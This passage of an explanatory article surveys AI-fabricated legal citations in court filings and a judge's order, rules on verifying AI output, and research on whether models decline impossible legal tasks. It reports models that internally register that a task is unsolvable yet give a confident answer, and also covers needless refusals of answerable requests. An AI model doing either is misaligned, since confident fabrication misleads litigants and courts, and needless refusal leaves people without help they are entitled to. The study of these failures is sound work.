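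A Westlaw AI tool also features in *Mercante v. Tarzia*, a defamation case between a video-game journalist and an online content creator. Defence counsel cited a nonexistent case, "A.M. v. City of New York, 2022 WL 17543173", for a point about fee motions. He admitted using an AI tool to find cases and filing them unchecked. *Commit or Abstain?* identifies Westlaw's tool as the source of propositions that he hadn't confirmed. This doesn't establish that the tool invented *A.M.*, which matters to anyone using *Mercante* as evidence about the product.

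On 2 October 2026, Judge Margo Brodie held that a lawyer had violated Rule 11, which requires lawyers to "read, and thereby confirm the existence and validity of" the authorities they rely on. Greenberg Traurig's *When Using AI Isn't An Excuse* (2026) explains why he was not penalized. Sanctions under Rule 11 are discretionary even after a clear violation. A magistrate judge had already chosen to warn him, and Judge Brodie could overturn that choice only if it was clearly wrong or contrary to law.

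Deleting an invented case doesn't repair a brief. In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, a federal court in Oregon considered a filing that removed the fake cases but kept the statements of law they had supported, which left those statements with no stated basis. Vaquill reports that the court found this was not a correction and called it a coverup. The penalties and fees in that case came to $110,204.38.

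### When the court makes the error

Rule 11 applies to people who file papers, so it doesn't cover a judge's own order. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate, a federal trial judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programs in public schools and universities. *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate* (Arrington, 2026) reports that the order named 11 plaintiffs who had never joined the case and two defendants nobody had sued. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the order also cited a nonexistent appellate decision, quoted legislative text that the legislature never wrote, and relied on declarations from fictitious people.

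The trial court explained that a law clerk had used a generative AI tool, said the draft should never have been docketed, and called the errors clerical. The Fifth Circuit disagreed in *Jackson Federation of Teachers v. Fitch*, decided on 22 October 2026. Robinson (2026), in *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*, reports that the panel threw out Judge Wingate's preliminary injunction and ordered a new judge for the case. The panel was concerned that an objective observer might question the impartiality of the proceedings.

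Missing authority can't explain most of these errors. The clerk had access to the parties' names and the text of the law, so much of the task was feasible, but the tool or the person using it still got it wrong. Having someone compare the draft with the complaint would have helped, while a better abstention rate might not have.

Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had used ChatGPT for research on an order that cited two nonexistent cases. The New York State Bar Association's *AI and the Courts* cites a December 2025 survey in which more than 60% of 112 responding federal judges reported using at least one AI tool in their judicial work, and 30% reported using AI for legal research. Judges who use these tools may have been more likely to respond, so the true share could be lower.

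### What the database can show

Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, listed 2,203 matters on 19 October 2026. Of these, 1,264 dated from 2026, and 933 involved a real authority cited for something it does not support. Hicks gives a later, rounder figure of more than 2,000 decisions by mid-November, more than 800 of which involved licensed lawyers. Other trackers cover single countries. The barrister Matthew Lee counted his hundredth British case, including suspected ones, in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (2026).

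Charlotin's database includes cases in which a court discusses AI use more than in passing and finds or implies that someone relied on hallucinated material. It also includes some decisions in which nobody confirmed the use of AI, which Charlotin describes as a judgment call. The count therefore shows that courts in many places have met the problem, and that both lawyers and self-represented litigants cause it. Of the 1,492 American entries Vaquill counted on 12 October, 885 involved self-represented litigants and 587 involved lawyers.

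Only 116 of those 587 lawyer entries record a professional sanction, and the median sum among the entries with a dollar figure was $3,000. The entries also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI without anyone objecting.

More than half of all matters date from the first ten months of 2026, but the number of cases may already be falling. Keckley (2026), in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, reports research finding that cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of that year. Both findings can be true if cases peaked early in 2026. Some of the fall may come from recent decisions that nobody had yet reported, so it's too early to conclude that sanctions or better models are reducing the number of cases.

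The 933 matters are 42% of the total, but misrepresentation makes up a smaller share of individual errors. Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* describes a company's analysis of 3,609 errors, of which 53% were fabricated citations, 26% misrepresented real cases and 20% were false quotations. One filing can contain many errors of several types. Charlotin's entry for *Mata* lists ten fabricated authorities, seven misrepresented ones and a false quotation. Misrepresentation is probably undercounted on either measure, because a misrepresented case is much harder to notice than an invented one.

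The database contains almost no evidence about abstention, because a model that correctly reports that it found no authority leaves no trace in a court decision. When a model did invent a case, the entry doesn't establish whether a real one would have served the same purpose.

### Who has to do what

Eight rules, proposals and sets of guidance are relevant to these cases. They differ in who has the duty and whether anyone must test a tool before using it.

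| Text | Status | Who carries the duty | Testing before use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal Rule 11 | In force | Whoever signs the filing | No, check the filing |
| State Bar of California proposal | Comment closed 6 August 2026; not adopted as of October 2026 | Lawyer | No, check the authorities |
| Texas proposal | Preliminary approval 26 June 2026 | Whoever signs the filing | No, check the authorities |
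| California Rule 10.430 | In force since 1 September 2025 | Court, its staff and judges | No, check the output |
| Interim guidance for US federal courts | Issued 31 July 2025 | Judges and staff | Allowed but not required |
| Guidance for judges in England and Wales | Revised October 2025 | Judge | No, check the output |
| Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 | Published for comment August 2025 | Party offering the output as evidence | Reliability shown before admission |
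| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Due 2 December 2027 | Mainly the vendor, partly the court | Yes |

The State Bar of California proposes to amend its rule on candour to the tribunal so that lawyers must verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. Like all bar rules, it would bind only lawyers. The Texas proposal would reach further, because everyone who signs a filing, including people without lawyers, would represent that its citations, quotations and holdings are not fabricated. Both proposals mostly spell out what *Noland* and Rule 11 already require, though an explicit promise may lead some people to check who otherwise wouldn't.

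California's Rule 10.430 requires any court that lets its staff or judges use generative AI to adopt a policy. The policy must require users to take reasonable steps to verify output and correct anything hallucinated. However, the rule covers judges only for work outside their role in deciding cases. When they use AI to decide a case, where the most is at stake, a separate standard of judicial administration applies, and it is only advisory.

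The interim guidance for US federal courts, issued eleven days after Judge Wingate's order, recommends that users independently verify everything an AI tool produces and cautions against delegating core judicial functions such as deciding cases. The guidance in England and Wales goes further on research, advising judges that AI is a poor way to find new information they can't verify independently. It also suggests asking self-represented litigants what checks they have made. The advice on research deals with missing authority by steering judges away from searches they can't check, so it doesn't require measuring any model's reliability.

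Proposed Rule 707 concerns AI output offered as evidence without an expert witness to explain it, such as a model's calculation of someone's tax. Under the proposal as published, the court could admit the calculation only if it met the standard for expert testimony, which requires sufficient facts and a reliable method, reliably applied. If the file listed the taxpayer as filing both jointly and separately, the other side could object that the facts don't determine the tax. The proposal would not cover invented cases in a brief, because a brief is argument, not evidence.

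The EU AI Act puts the heaviest duty on vendors. Its high-risk category includes systems that help a judicial authority research and interpret facts and law, or apply the law to a set of facts. The vendor must test such a system against metrics and thresholds set in advance before putting it on the market, and must state its accuracy in the instructions. A court that uses the system must follow those instructions, assign people to oversee it and monitor how it works. A tool that a law firm uses to draft its own briefs falls outside this category, so the Act's duties for courts would not have covered the use of ChatGPT in *Mata*.

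None of the eight requires a measured abstention rate. The EU Act comes closest, but it leaves the choice of metric largely to the vendor, who could report accuracy on questions that all have answers. The Act also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and inconsistencies in the environment where they operate, which a regulator could reasonably read to include contradictory case files. Neither the Act nor Rule 707 gives a number, but under the rule a judge could ask for a method's known error rate, as judges already may with expert evidence.

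Professional guidance is no more specific. Under the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512, quoted by Vaquill, the amount of verification "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task." That is sensible, but a firm can't apply it well without knowing how often its tool answers when it should decline, and the opinion doesn't require anyone to find out. *Commit or Abstain?* recommends publishing a tool's wrong-pick rate and false abstention rate alongside its accuracy.

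### Whether reading every authority is enough

The signer's duty is useful because it applies to any tool, including future versions, and doesn't depend on proving that anyone used AI. Courts often can't tell whether anyone did. For 466 of the 587 American lawyer entries that Vaquill counted, the database lists the tool as "Implied" or "Unidentified". A rule that banned or licensed particular products would be hard to enforce against filings like these.

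Reading a cited case also catches misrepresentation, which, as Hicks points out, a free lookup such as CourtListener's can't. The person who signs can usually do this reading with the least effort, because she already knows what the case is supposed to prove. The other side and the court have to work that out first.

But reading every cited case isn't quite enough, even for a careful lawyer. An opinion's text doesn't change when a higher court sets it aside, so someone has to look up its later history in a citator, a service that tracks how courts have treated each decision. The established citators require paid subscriptions, but Free Law Project, the nonprofit behind CourtListener, is building a free one. Hicks also cites tests of AI-written briefs in which the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client had no need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings,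 and reading the cited cases would not reveal the missing arguments.

The duty to check citations is hardest on people who can't open the cited authorities. The invented citation in *Mercante* had a Westlaw number, and someone without Westlaw can't easily tell an invented number from a real one. Practice Source's *Two Solutions for Hallucinated Citations to Unpublished Cases* credits this point to a lawyer who was himself responsible for hallucinated citations. He was right, though that doesn't excuse him. Limited access was also an issue in *Mata*, where counsel blamed a research subscription that covered little federal case law.

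UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that the major legal research platforms now also warn subscribers when a decision discusses hallucinated authority. Westlaw adds its notice within a day or two of the decision entering its database. Without such a warning, a search for an invented case could lead to a genuine opinion that mentions it, and an inexperienced reader might conclude that the case is real.

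Liu and colleagues argue that sanctions come too late, fall unevenly, and leave the lack of access unchanged. Self-represented people often don't know that a model can invent a case, and a penalty can't deter someone who doesn't know they are doing anything wrong. Some judges take this into account. Bloomberg Law's *NY Judges Go Easy on AI Mistakes When They Come From Non-Lawyers* (2026) found at least 13 New York cases involving AI mistakes in a year. Six involved self-represented litigants, none of whom received a large fine. The other side still has to check filings for these mistakes when judges are lenient.

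The access problem is limited, though. Liu and colleagues found matches in CourtListener for about 90% of the citations they looked up from ordinary briefs. At that rate, a person whose draft has 11 citations can't check about one of them for free, but she can leave it out. She may lose a useful precedent, but she will have read the rest. This only works if she knows she has to check and can understand the opinions, which many people can't do even with free access.

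Omitting a case from her own filing doesn't help a self-represented litigant check the cases in the other side's brief. A local rule in the federal courts in Manhattan and Brooklyn requires lawyers to give a self-represented opponent copies of any cited cases that are unpublished or available only in computer databases. Extending the rule to every filing would make each lawyer open the opinion before citing it, with little extra work. The copies would have to come from a court or a recognised database, because the lawyers in *Mata* supplied copies of fake opinions.

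## Whether skill at ordinary tasks predicts declining impossible ones

A firm choosing a model can usually look up its accuracy on ordinary legal tasks, but rarely its abstention rate. If more accurate models were also better at declining impossible tasks, the firm could choose by accuracy alone. Three of the experiments measured both abilities in the same models. Zhang and colleagues conclude that skill doesn't guarantee caution, as do Sadowski and Chudziak, but none of the three papers calculates how closely the two abilities are related.

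### Three experiments compared

Rank correlation measures how closely two rankings of the same models agree. It is 1 if the rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and near 0 if they are unrelated.

The six generative models in *Commit or Abstain?* are a convenient example because none of them tie. The table ranks them by accuracy on the original CaseHOLD questions and by how well they avoided picking a holding when the right one was missing.

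| Model | Accuracy rank | Rank for avoiding wrong picks | Difference (d) | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2 | 4 | −2 | 4 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 3 | 5 | −2 | 4 |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Mistral Small 2603 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 |

The squared differences add up to 16. With n models, the formula is

Rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

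which gives 1 − 96/210, or 0.54. The same method gives these results for all three experiments:

| Experiment | Skill | Caution | Models | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-ply argument | Factor recall | Abstaining when no factor is shared | All 8 | 0.32 |
| | | | 7, without GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| CaseHOLD | Accuracy, original questions | Avoiding wrong picks | 6 generative | 0.54 |
| | | | All 10 | 0.72 |
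| Tax | Clean accuracy | Abstaining on contradictions | All 6 | −0.43 |
| | | | 4 most accurate | 0.40 |
| Tax | Clean accuracy | Abstaining on missing facts | All 6 | −0.31 |
| | | | 4 most accurate | −0.60 |

*Original calculations for this reference, from the tables published by Zhang and colleagues, Sadowski and Chudziak, and* Commit or Abstain? *The three-ply figures include a correction for three models tied at zero abstention.*

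More accurate models are more cautious on CaseHOLD but less cautious in the tax experiment. The three-ply result depends almost entirely on GPT-4o. Similarly, removing Gemini from the six generative models lowers their correlation from 0.54 to 0.20.

Samples this small can produce large correlations by chance. If accuracy and caution were unrelated, a sample of six models would show a correlation of 0.54 or stronger, in either direction, about 30% of the time. The rough 95% intervals are −0.5 to 0.9 for the six generative models on CaseHOLD and −0.9 to 0.6 for the six models in the contradiction test, so the true relationship could be the same in both.

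Only the correlation of 0.72 across all ten CaseHOLD models would be unlikely to arise by chance (a probability of about 2%). Part of that correlation comes from mixing decision models with generative ones. Three of the four decision models were more accurate and made wrong picks less often than every generative model except Gemini. Among the four decision models alone, the correlation is only 0.20.

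### Why the results differ

The experiments test different skills. In the three-ply test, a model has to detect that two lists have nothing in common. A contradictory tax file contains everything needed for a calculation, so the model has to detect that two statements conflict. When the holding is missing from the options, it has to reject even the closest option. A model can be good at one of these and poor at another. In the tax test, for example, Gemini 2.5 Flash usually abstained when a fact was missing but rarely when statements conflicted.

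Outside law, the relationship between accuracy and abstention also varies by task. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. More accurate models tended to abstain more often on maths problems with necessary information removed, but less often on questions whose answers had changed since the models' training. Model size had almost no effect on average abstention.

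The experiments also differed in how a model could abstain. CaseHOLD listed "none" among the options, the tax test accepted null, and the three-ply test required a particular phrase. These details can matter more than the choice of model. For example, GPT-4o's abstention rate fell from 87% to zero with the different prompt and scoring rule that Zhang and Ashley used.

The mix of models explains much of the tax result. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered directly, had by far the lowest clean accuracy, and Claude abstained on the most contradictions. Without these two models, the correlation between clean accuracy and abstention rises from −0.43 to 0.40 for contradictions. But it becomes more negative for missing facts, because Qwen3.7-Plus was the second most accurate model and abstained least often.

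Only the three-ply experiment, which tested eight models from mid-2025, measures argument generation, the task closest to drafting a brief. In the other two, the model returns a number or picks an option. The three-ply correlation also depends on how skill is measured. It is 0.32 with factor recall, which rewards thoroughness, and 0.17 with hallucination accuracy on the same arguable triples.

### Detecting a problem and being willing to decline

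A model's abstention rate depends both on how well it distinguishes infeasible tasks from feasible ones and on how readily it declines when it detects a possible problem. The correlations above can't separate these two factors.

On CaseHOLD, how readily a generative model declines to answer seems to matter at least as much as its accuracy. The models that most often declined questions with a correct holding also tended to make the fewest wrong picks when the correct holding was missing. The rank correlation is 0.77, compared with 0.54 between accuracy and fewer wrong picks. Results from six models don't establish whether either relationship holds more widely.

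The decision models allow a better test because their probabilities show how well they separate the two kinds of question, regardless of where a user sets the threshold for abstaining. The four models rank in the same order on this ability as on accuracy on the original questions, with pplx-decider first and GPT-6 Luna Decisions last. If the two rankings were unrelated, they would match by chance one time in 24.

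Training Qwen3-8B on correct answers had a similar effect. Its accuracy on the altered questions rose from 43.6% to 74.9%, and its AUROC, which measures how well it separates the two kinds of question, rose from 0.658 to 0.889. But its wrong-pick rate also rose, because the untrained model had answered "none" to most questions of both kinds. Training made the model better at detecting missing authority and less ready to decline, so the wrong-pick rate alone would give the false impression that the model had become worse at handling missing authority.

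Skill may therefore predict detection better than it predicts abstention, but the tax experiment doesn't support this. Accuracy on clean cases had almost no relation to how many contradictions a model found in the separate verification call (rank correlation 0.06). Detection rates were all between 68% and 83%, so there was little variation to predict.

### How grading rewards a guess

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that models may answer impossible questions partly because developers train and compare them on tests that never reward declining. Three of the paper's four authors work at OpenAI.

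Suppose a test has 100 multiple-choice questions about holdings, each with five options and one correct answer. Two models can each answer 70 of the questions correctly and could only guess at the other 30. The first leaves those 30 blank and scores 70. The second guesses and gets about six of them right, so it scores about 76 but also gives about 24 wrong answers. The second model would rank higher on a leaderboard, although a lawyer would probably prefer the first.

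The proposed remedy is to state a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deduct points for mistakes. A correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. For a model with probability p of being right, the expected score from answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t)

which is above zero exactly when p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, each mistake costs 3 points. (The paper prints a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but its formula gives 3.) The guesser's score falls to 76 − 72 = 4, while the cautious model still has 70.

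Kalai and colleagues examined ten widely used benchmarks. Nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for admitting uncertainty, and the tenth gave partial credit at most. They argue that adding a few hallucination tests won't help much while the main leaderboards still reward guessing. Ravikumar (2026), in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*, makes the same complaint about four prominent benchmarks and adds that a model gets no credit for declining a question whose answer key is wrong.

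This argument applies less directly to infeasible tasks, because it concerns questions that have an answer the model may not know, where a guess has some chance of being right. When two precedents share nothing with the case, no argument from them can be right. A test that included such cases could therefore reward abstention even with simple right-or-wrong grading, but ordinary benchmarks such as LegalBench leave such cases out.

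This can explain the legal results only if the habit of answering carries over from feasible tasks to infeasible ones. Some evidence suggests that it does. Ravikumar describes an experiment by Yin and colleagues in which training models on school maths problems, without any tools, made them more likely to call software tools that weren't available.

Grading alone doesn't explain why abstention rates in the three-ply test ranged from 0% to 87%, since developers all face much the same leaderboards. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which come from the same company, were at opposite ends of that range. Grading also doesn't explain why one model abstains when an income figure is missing but calculates an answer despite a contradiction.

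Kalai and colleagues give a separate explanation for fabrication, based on facts that a model has seen too rarely to learn. They expect a model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong before any further training if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once. Models could make similar errors about rarely discussed cases, which would fit Dahl and colleagues' finding that models did worse on less prominent cases. But the rarity of facts in training wouldn't explain a spurious argument made entirely from facts in the prompt.

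### What reasoning training does to abstention

Reasoning models are better than ordinary ones at many tasks with a correct answer, but the training may make them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B and s1.1, with the models they were built from, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 2.5 32B. Abstention was 24% worse on average after reasoning training, and it fell even on maths and science questions, which this kind of training targets.

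Researchers tested s1.1 with its reasoning cut off at lengths from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With longer reasoning, it solved more of the answerable problems, but it abstained about as often on one set of unanswerable maths problems and less often on another. It sometimes invented information that a problem lacked and then gave a definite answer.

The widely quoted 24% drop averages only two pairs of models, as Ravikumar points out. Changing the reasoning effort of OpenAI's o1 gave mixed results. A small language model classified which responses were abstentions, and it matched human judgments on 88% of a sample. Its classification errors could blur small differences but seem unlikely to have created the whole drop.

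*Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) provides better evidence, from six model families. The study used 500 questions from each of two benchmarks, including AbstentionBench. The prompt warned models that information might be missing and told them to abstain and stop reasoning if it was. Every reasoning model still did worse at abstaining than at answering. The versions trained only to follow instructions did better at abstaining than at answering, although that result came from four of the six pairs.

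The reasoning models usually raised the missing information within about the first quarter of their written reasoning, but they kept going and wrote at least as much on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people on 24 questions and analysed responses from 83 participants. People spent about as long on both kinds of question and recognised the unanswerable ones better than the reasoning models did.

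A model might mention a gap early because the prompt suggested it, then dismiss it, so the mention doesn't prove that the model concluded the task was impossible. But *AbstentionBench* also found cases where models expressed uncertainty in their reasoning and still gave a definite answer, and *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally register whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain.

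The tax experiment fits this pattern. The four models that found most of the contradictions when checking but rarely abstained when calculating were all reasoning models. The two models that answered directly were also much less accurate, so Sadowski and Chudziak can't separate the effect of reasoning from that of general ability.

The three-ply results give no sign that reasoning harms abstention. The two reasoning models had the second- and fourth-highest abstention rates of the eight. One of them, the DeepSeek model that did poorly in *AbstentionBench*, abstained on 23% of infeasible triples. Llama-3-70B, an older relative of the DeepSeek model's base model, abstained on 3%. The comparison is imperfect, but it is a reason not to assume that the 24% loss applies to legal argument.

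### When skill and caution go together

In two of the three legal experiments, the most skilled model was also among the most cautious. GPT-4o had the best factor recall and the highest abstention rate in the three-ply test. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the most accurate model on CaseHOLD, made the fewest wrong choices among the generative models. It rarely declined questions that had a correct holding, so it wasn't just refusing more often.

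These examples show that developers don't have to give up accuracy to get caution. A buyer may not get both, however, since GPT-4o's caution disappeared under another prompt and Gemini still made many wrong picks.

Training can also improve abstention without a large loss of skill. Tsvilodub and colleagues trained several small reasoning models using a method that rewarded correct responses and penalized further reasoning once a model had established whether information was missing. Abstention performance rose by 14.7% on average, written reasoning became 44% shorter, and the models kept most of their ability to answer. The training questions came from the same two benchmarks as the test questions, so the gains could be smaller on legal files.

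Different stages of training can have opposite effects on abstention. Kirichenko and colleagues tested Tülu, a family of open models, at successive stages of training. Learning from example answers and from preferences between answers generally improved abstention, though not when the question left out necessary context. A later stage, which rewarded answers that software could check, made abstention worse. This is consistent with Kalai and colleagues' argument about incentives and suggests that the effect depends on what developers reward, not on reasoning itself. A prompt describing when to abstain also helped both ordinary and reasoning models.

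### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would need far more models. It takes about 30 to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rank correlation of 0.5 at the 5% significance level. They should come from many developers, because several versions of one model aren't independent evidence. The sample should also include pairs of models that differ only in reasoning training.

Every model would attempt the same legal tasks, each in a feasible and an infeasible version. For example, a trade-secret dispute would come with a precedent that shares a factor with it in the feasible version and a precedent that shares none in the infeasible version. Other pairs would cover missing facts, contradictions, absent holdings and false premises. Lawyers would have to agree on which versions are infeasible before seeing any model's answers. About 200 infeasible tasks of each kind would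 give an abstention rate accurate to within about seven percentage points.

The researchers would offer abstention in the same way throughout, then repeat the test with other wordings. They would report both abstention and false abstention, and ask each model in a separate request whether the task was feasible. The answers to that question would show whether a model failed to detect the problem or detected it and answered anyway.

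Some tasks should require a full written argument, with lawyers grading whether it has the basis it needs. Researchers could then measure how strongly accuracy on ordinary tasks correlates with declining each kind of impossible task. If the correlation were strong for missing holdings but near zero for contradictory facts, a firm could use accuracy to help choose a research tool but not a tax assistant.

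## Tests and controls before a court or vendor relies on outputs

A model's accuracy on ordinary tasks is a poor guide to how often it declines impossible ones, so a court or firm has to measure its refusals directly. An acceptance test does this with a fixed set of tasks and pass marks agreed in advance. The test described here is a proposal. Researchers have tried most of its parts separately, but nobody appears to have published results from running the whole test on a commercial legal product.

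### Pairing each task with an impossible twin

Like the study proposed above, the test uses pairs of feasible and infeasible tasks. The buyer takes the feasible tasks from its own past files, choosing ones for which lawyers know the right answer, and changes each as little as possible to make an infeasible version.

| Kind of defect | Feasible task | Infeasible twin |
|---|---|---|
| No shared basis | Argue from a precedent that also involved a nondisclosure agreement | Use a precedent that shares no factor with the case |
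| Missing fact | Find the deadline for a repairs claim, given the location and the date of notice | Remove the date |
| Contradictory facts | Calculate Alice's tax when she and Bob file separately | Add a page on which they file jointly |
| No correct option | Choose the right authority from a list of search results | Remove that authority and others on the same topic |
| False premise | Explain why Justice Scalia dissented in *Obergefell* | Explain why Justice Ginsburg dissented |

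Pairing prevents a product from passing by refusing everything. AbstentionBench, a general test, has the same safeguard because each of its datasets mixes answerable and unanswerable questions, according to *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (2026). In that study, 3,678 of the 8,220 prompts were unanswerable. But AbstentionBench puts every question in one of those two classes, and many legal requests need a third class for requests that can be answered only in part. The tenant who left out her location should get the general steps but no deadline, so the buyer has to mark which parts of a request the product should answer.

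The unanswerable version of each test question also needs to come with material that looks relevant. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* tested four open models on questions about criminal law in Victoria, Australia, after removing the passage that held the answer and others on the same topic. The models correctly declined to answer 95.0% of the time when given ten random passages, but only 74.0% of the time when the passages were chosen by keyword search and 73.8% when they were chosen for similar meaning. A vendor could therefore raise its measured abstention rate by about 20 percentage points by testing with obviously irrelevant material.

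Tests should also include contradictions between documents, which are much harder to spot than contradictions between neighbouring sentences. *LegalWiz* describes software that generates legal documents containing contradictions for such tests. Lawyers would still have to check the results, because some apparent contradictions are consistent under the law. For example, Alice can have a son but no dependents if her son doesn't legally qualify as a dependent.

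At least two lawyers should label each pair before anyone sees the product's output. The buyer then runs the product as its staff will use it, with the same prompt, database and settings. The buyer reports the abstention rate for each kind of defect, along with false abstention and clean accuracy on the feasible twins. A single average could hide a serious weakness. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash abstained on most tax cases with missing facts but on few with contradictions.

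### How many tasks are enough

A perfect score on a small test proves little. If a product fails on a share p of infeasible tasks, the probability that it completes n independent ones without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the failure rate at which that probability drops to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

With no failures in 30 trials, the true failure rate could still be 9.5%. With none in 300, the limit is about 1%. (The earlier limit of 11% for 30 triples comes from a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

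A test with 300 infeasible tasks has only 60 for each of the five kinds of defect. If the product makes no mistakes, the upper limit on its error rate is about 1% for the whole mix but 5% for any one kind. Reaching 1% for every kind would take 1,500 infeasible tasks and as many feasible twins. That is probably too many for a small court, though several courts could share a set. The tasks also have to differ in more than their details, because results on 300 versions of Alice's tax return would be weak evidence of how the product handles other people's returns.

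Most products will fail sometimes. If one fails three of 300 tests, the 95% confidence interval for its failure rate runs from 0.3% to 2.9%, so a court that could tolerate a rate of up to 2% couldn't yet conclude that the product meets that limit.

The buyer should repeat the test after every change to the model, prompt or database. Lou and Shin cite a 2025 study by Yang and colleagues in which prompts with missing information were twice as likely as complete ones to give worse results after such a change. In the same study, models silently assumed a value for the missing information 41.1% of the time.

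Reusing the same tasks makes a drop in reliability easier to detect. For example, an updated product might answer 20 infeasible tasks that the old version declined, and decline six that the old version answered. If the update made no difference, those 26 changes should split about evenly, and McNemar's test gives about a 1% chance of a split at least this uneven. The buyer also has to keep the tasks private, or the vendor could train the next version on them.

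### What the rates mean for a caseload

Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests and 5% of them are infeasible. The model abstains on 80% of the infeasible requests and wrongly declines 5% of the others.

| | Infeasible requests | Feasible requests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model abstains | 400 | 475 | 875 |
| Model answers | 100 | 9,025 | 9,125 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

The service gives 100 spurious answers and 475 needless refusals. The false abstention rate is only 5%, but feasible requests outnumber infeasible ones by 19 to 1, so more than half of all refusals are wrong.

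Making the model more cautious might not help. If a stricter setting raised the abstention rate to 90% and the false abstention rate to 10%, it would produce 50 fewer spurious answers and 475 more needless refusals. The change would be worthwhile only if a spurious answer were more than 9.5 times as bad as a needless refusal.

The assumed rates may be optimistic. In the Victorian test, when keyword search chose the surrounding passages, the models declined 74% of unanswerable questions but attempted only 75% of answerable ones. At those rates, the same caseload would produce 130 answers to unanswerable questions and about 2,375 refusals of answerable ones.

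When a model refuses needlessly, a lawyer usually loses some time, since she can do the research herself. A tenant without a lawyer may have nobody else to ask and could miss her deadline. A spurious answer may also harm her more than it would harm a lawyer. Lou and Shin argue that people without lawyers are less able to notice a model's errors, especially when an answer agrees with a mistaken legal belief they already hold. Because both kinds of error may harm these people more, a court can't solve the problem by making the model refuse more often. It would do better to include in each refusal the missing fact and a referral to someone who can help.

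### Checks that a program can make

An ordinary program can catch some infeasible requests before a model answers. For the trade-secret triples, it is enough to check that the precedent shares a factor with the current case and that the side citing the precedent won it. For tax, a program can require an amount for each person's income and reject a file with two filing statuses. These checks take almost no computing power and make no mistakes if the inputs are correct.

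Getting correct inputs is the hard part. Zhang and Ashley treat identifying factors as a separate, earlier step and leave full-text documents to future work. Even a small error rate in identifying factors would make many infeasible triples look arguable.

Required fields can also create errors. If a form won't accept a blank, a litigant who has forgotten when she notified her landlord may guess, and the program will treat the file as complete. An "I don't know" box would avoid that. The form also won't collect a fact that nobody thought to include.

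### An explicit way to abstain

If a request passes these checks, the model still needs a way to decline it. In *The Factuality of Large Language Models in the Legal Domain*, El Hamdani, Bonald and colleagues (2024) asked eight small open models, all now obsolete, 8,920 factual questions, such as who wrote the majority opinion in a case. They compared the models' responses with and without an instruction to respond "I don't know" when the model didn't know.

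Here, precision is the share of answered questions that a model got right, and recall is the share of all questions that it got right.

| Model | Precision, without / with instruction | Recall, without / with instruction | Abstained, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SaulLM | 62.9 / 81.2 | 62.9 / 48.9 | 39.8 |
| Gemma-7B | 32.8 / 65.8 | 29.9 / 45.8 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60.3 / 62.6 | 60.0 / 60.8 | 2.8 |
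| RecurrentGemma-2B | 51.0 / 50.8 | 48.5 / 44.5 | 12.6 |
| Llama-2-7B | 42.2 / 47.2 | 41.8 / 7.9 | 83.2 |

*Percentages for five of the eight models, from El Hamdani and colleagues. The prompts included five worked examples.*

For SaulLM, a model with extra training on legal texts, the instruction removed about 258 wrong answers per 1,000 questions, but also 140 right ones. Llama-2-7B abstained far more often but almost at random, because about 41% of the answers it withheld would have been right, close to its precision without the instruction. The instruction did not help RecurrentGemma-2B. When the prompt contained no worked examples, the instruction lowered precision for five of the eight models.

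El Hamdani and colleagues credit legal training for SaulLM's precision of 81%, compared with 63% for Mistral-7B, the model it was built from. But without the instruction to abstain, their precision differed by only three points. Most of the gap therefore seems to come from SaulLM abstaining more often.

All of these questions had answers, so the study tested whether models held back poor guesses, not whether they recognised impossible tasks. An instruction can also fail because of its wording, as GPT-4o's results with different prompts showed. A safer format might have a fixed code for abstention, which software can detect, and a separate field for the reason, which a person can read.

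### A separate check of the argument

The contradiction gate for tax cases uses one verification call. Zhang and Ashley's "reflective multi-agent" method checks legal arguments with several calls to the same model in different roles.

In the first role, the model drafts one side's argument. As "Factor Analyst", it checks the factors cited in the draft against those in the three cases and flags any that don't belong. It must return "TERMINATE" if that side has no basis for an argument. As "Argument Polisher", it suggests improvements to the draft. The model may revise the argument once, and both checks run again. The process repeats for each of the three plies, so one complete argument takes up to 18 model calls.

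| Model | No shared factor, long prompt / reflective method | Precedents on the wrong side, long prompt / reflective method | Recall on arguable triples, reflective method |
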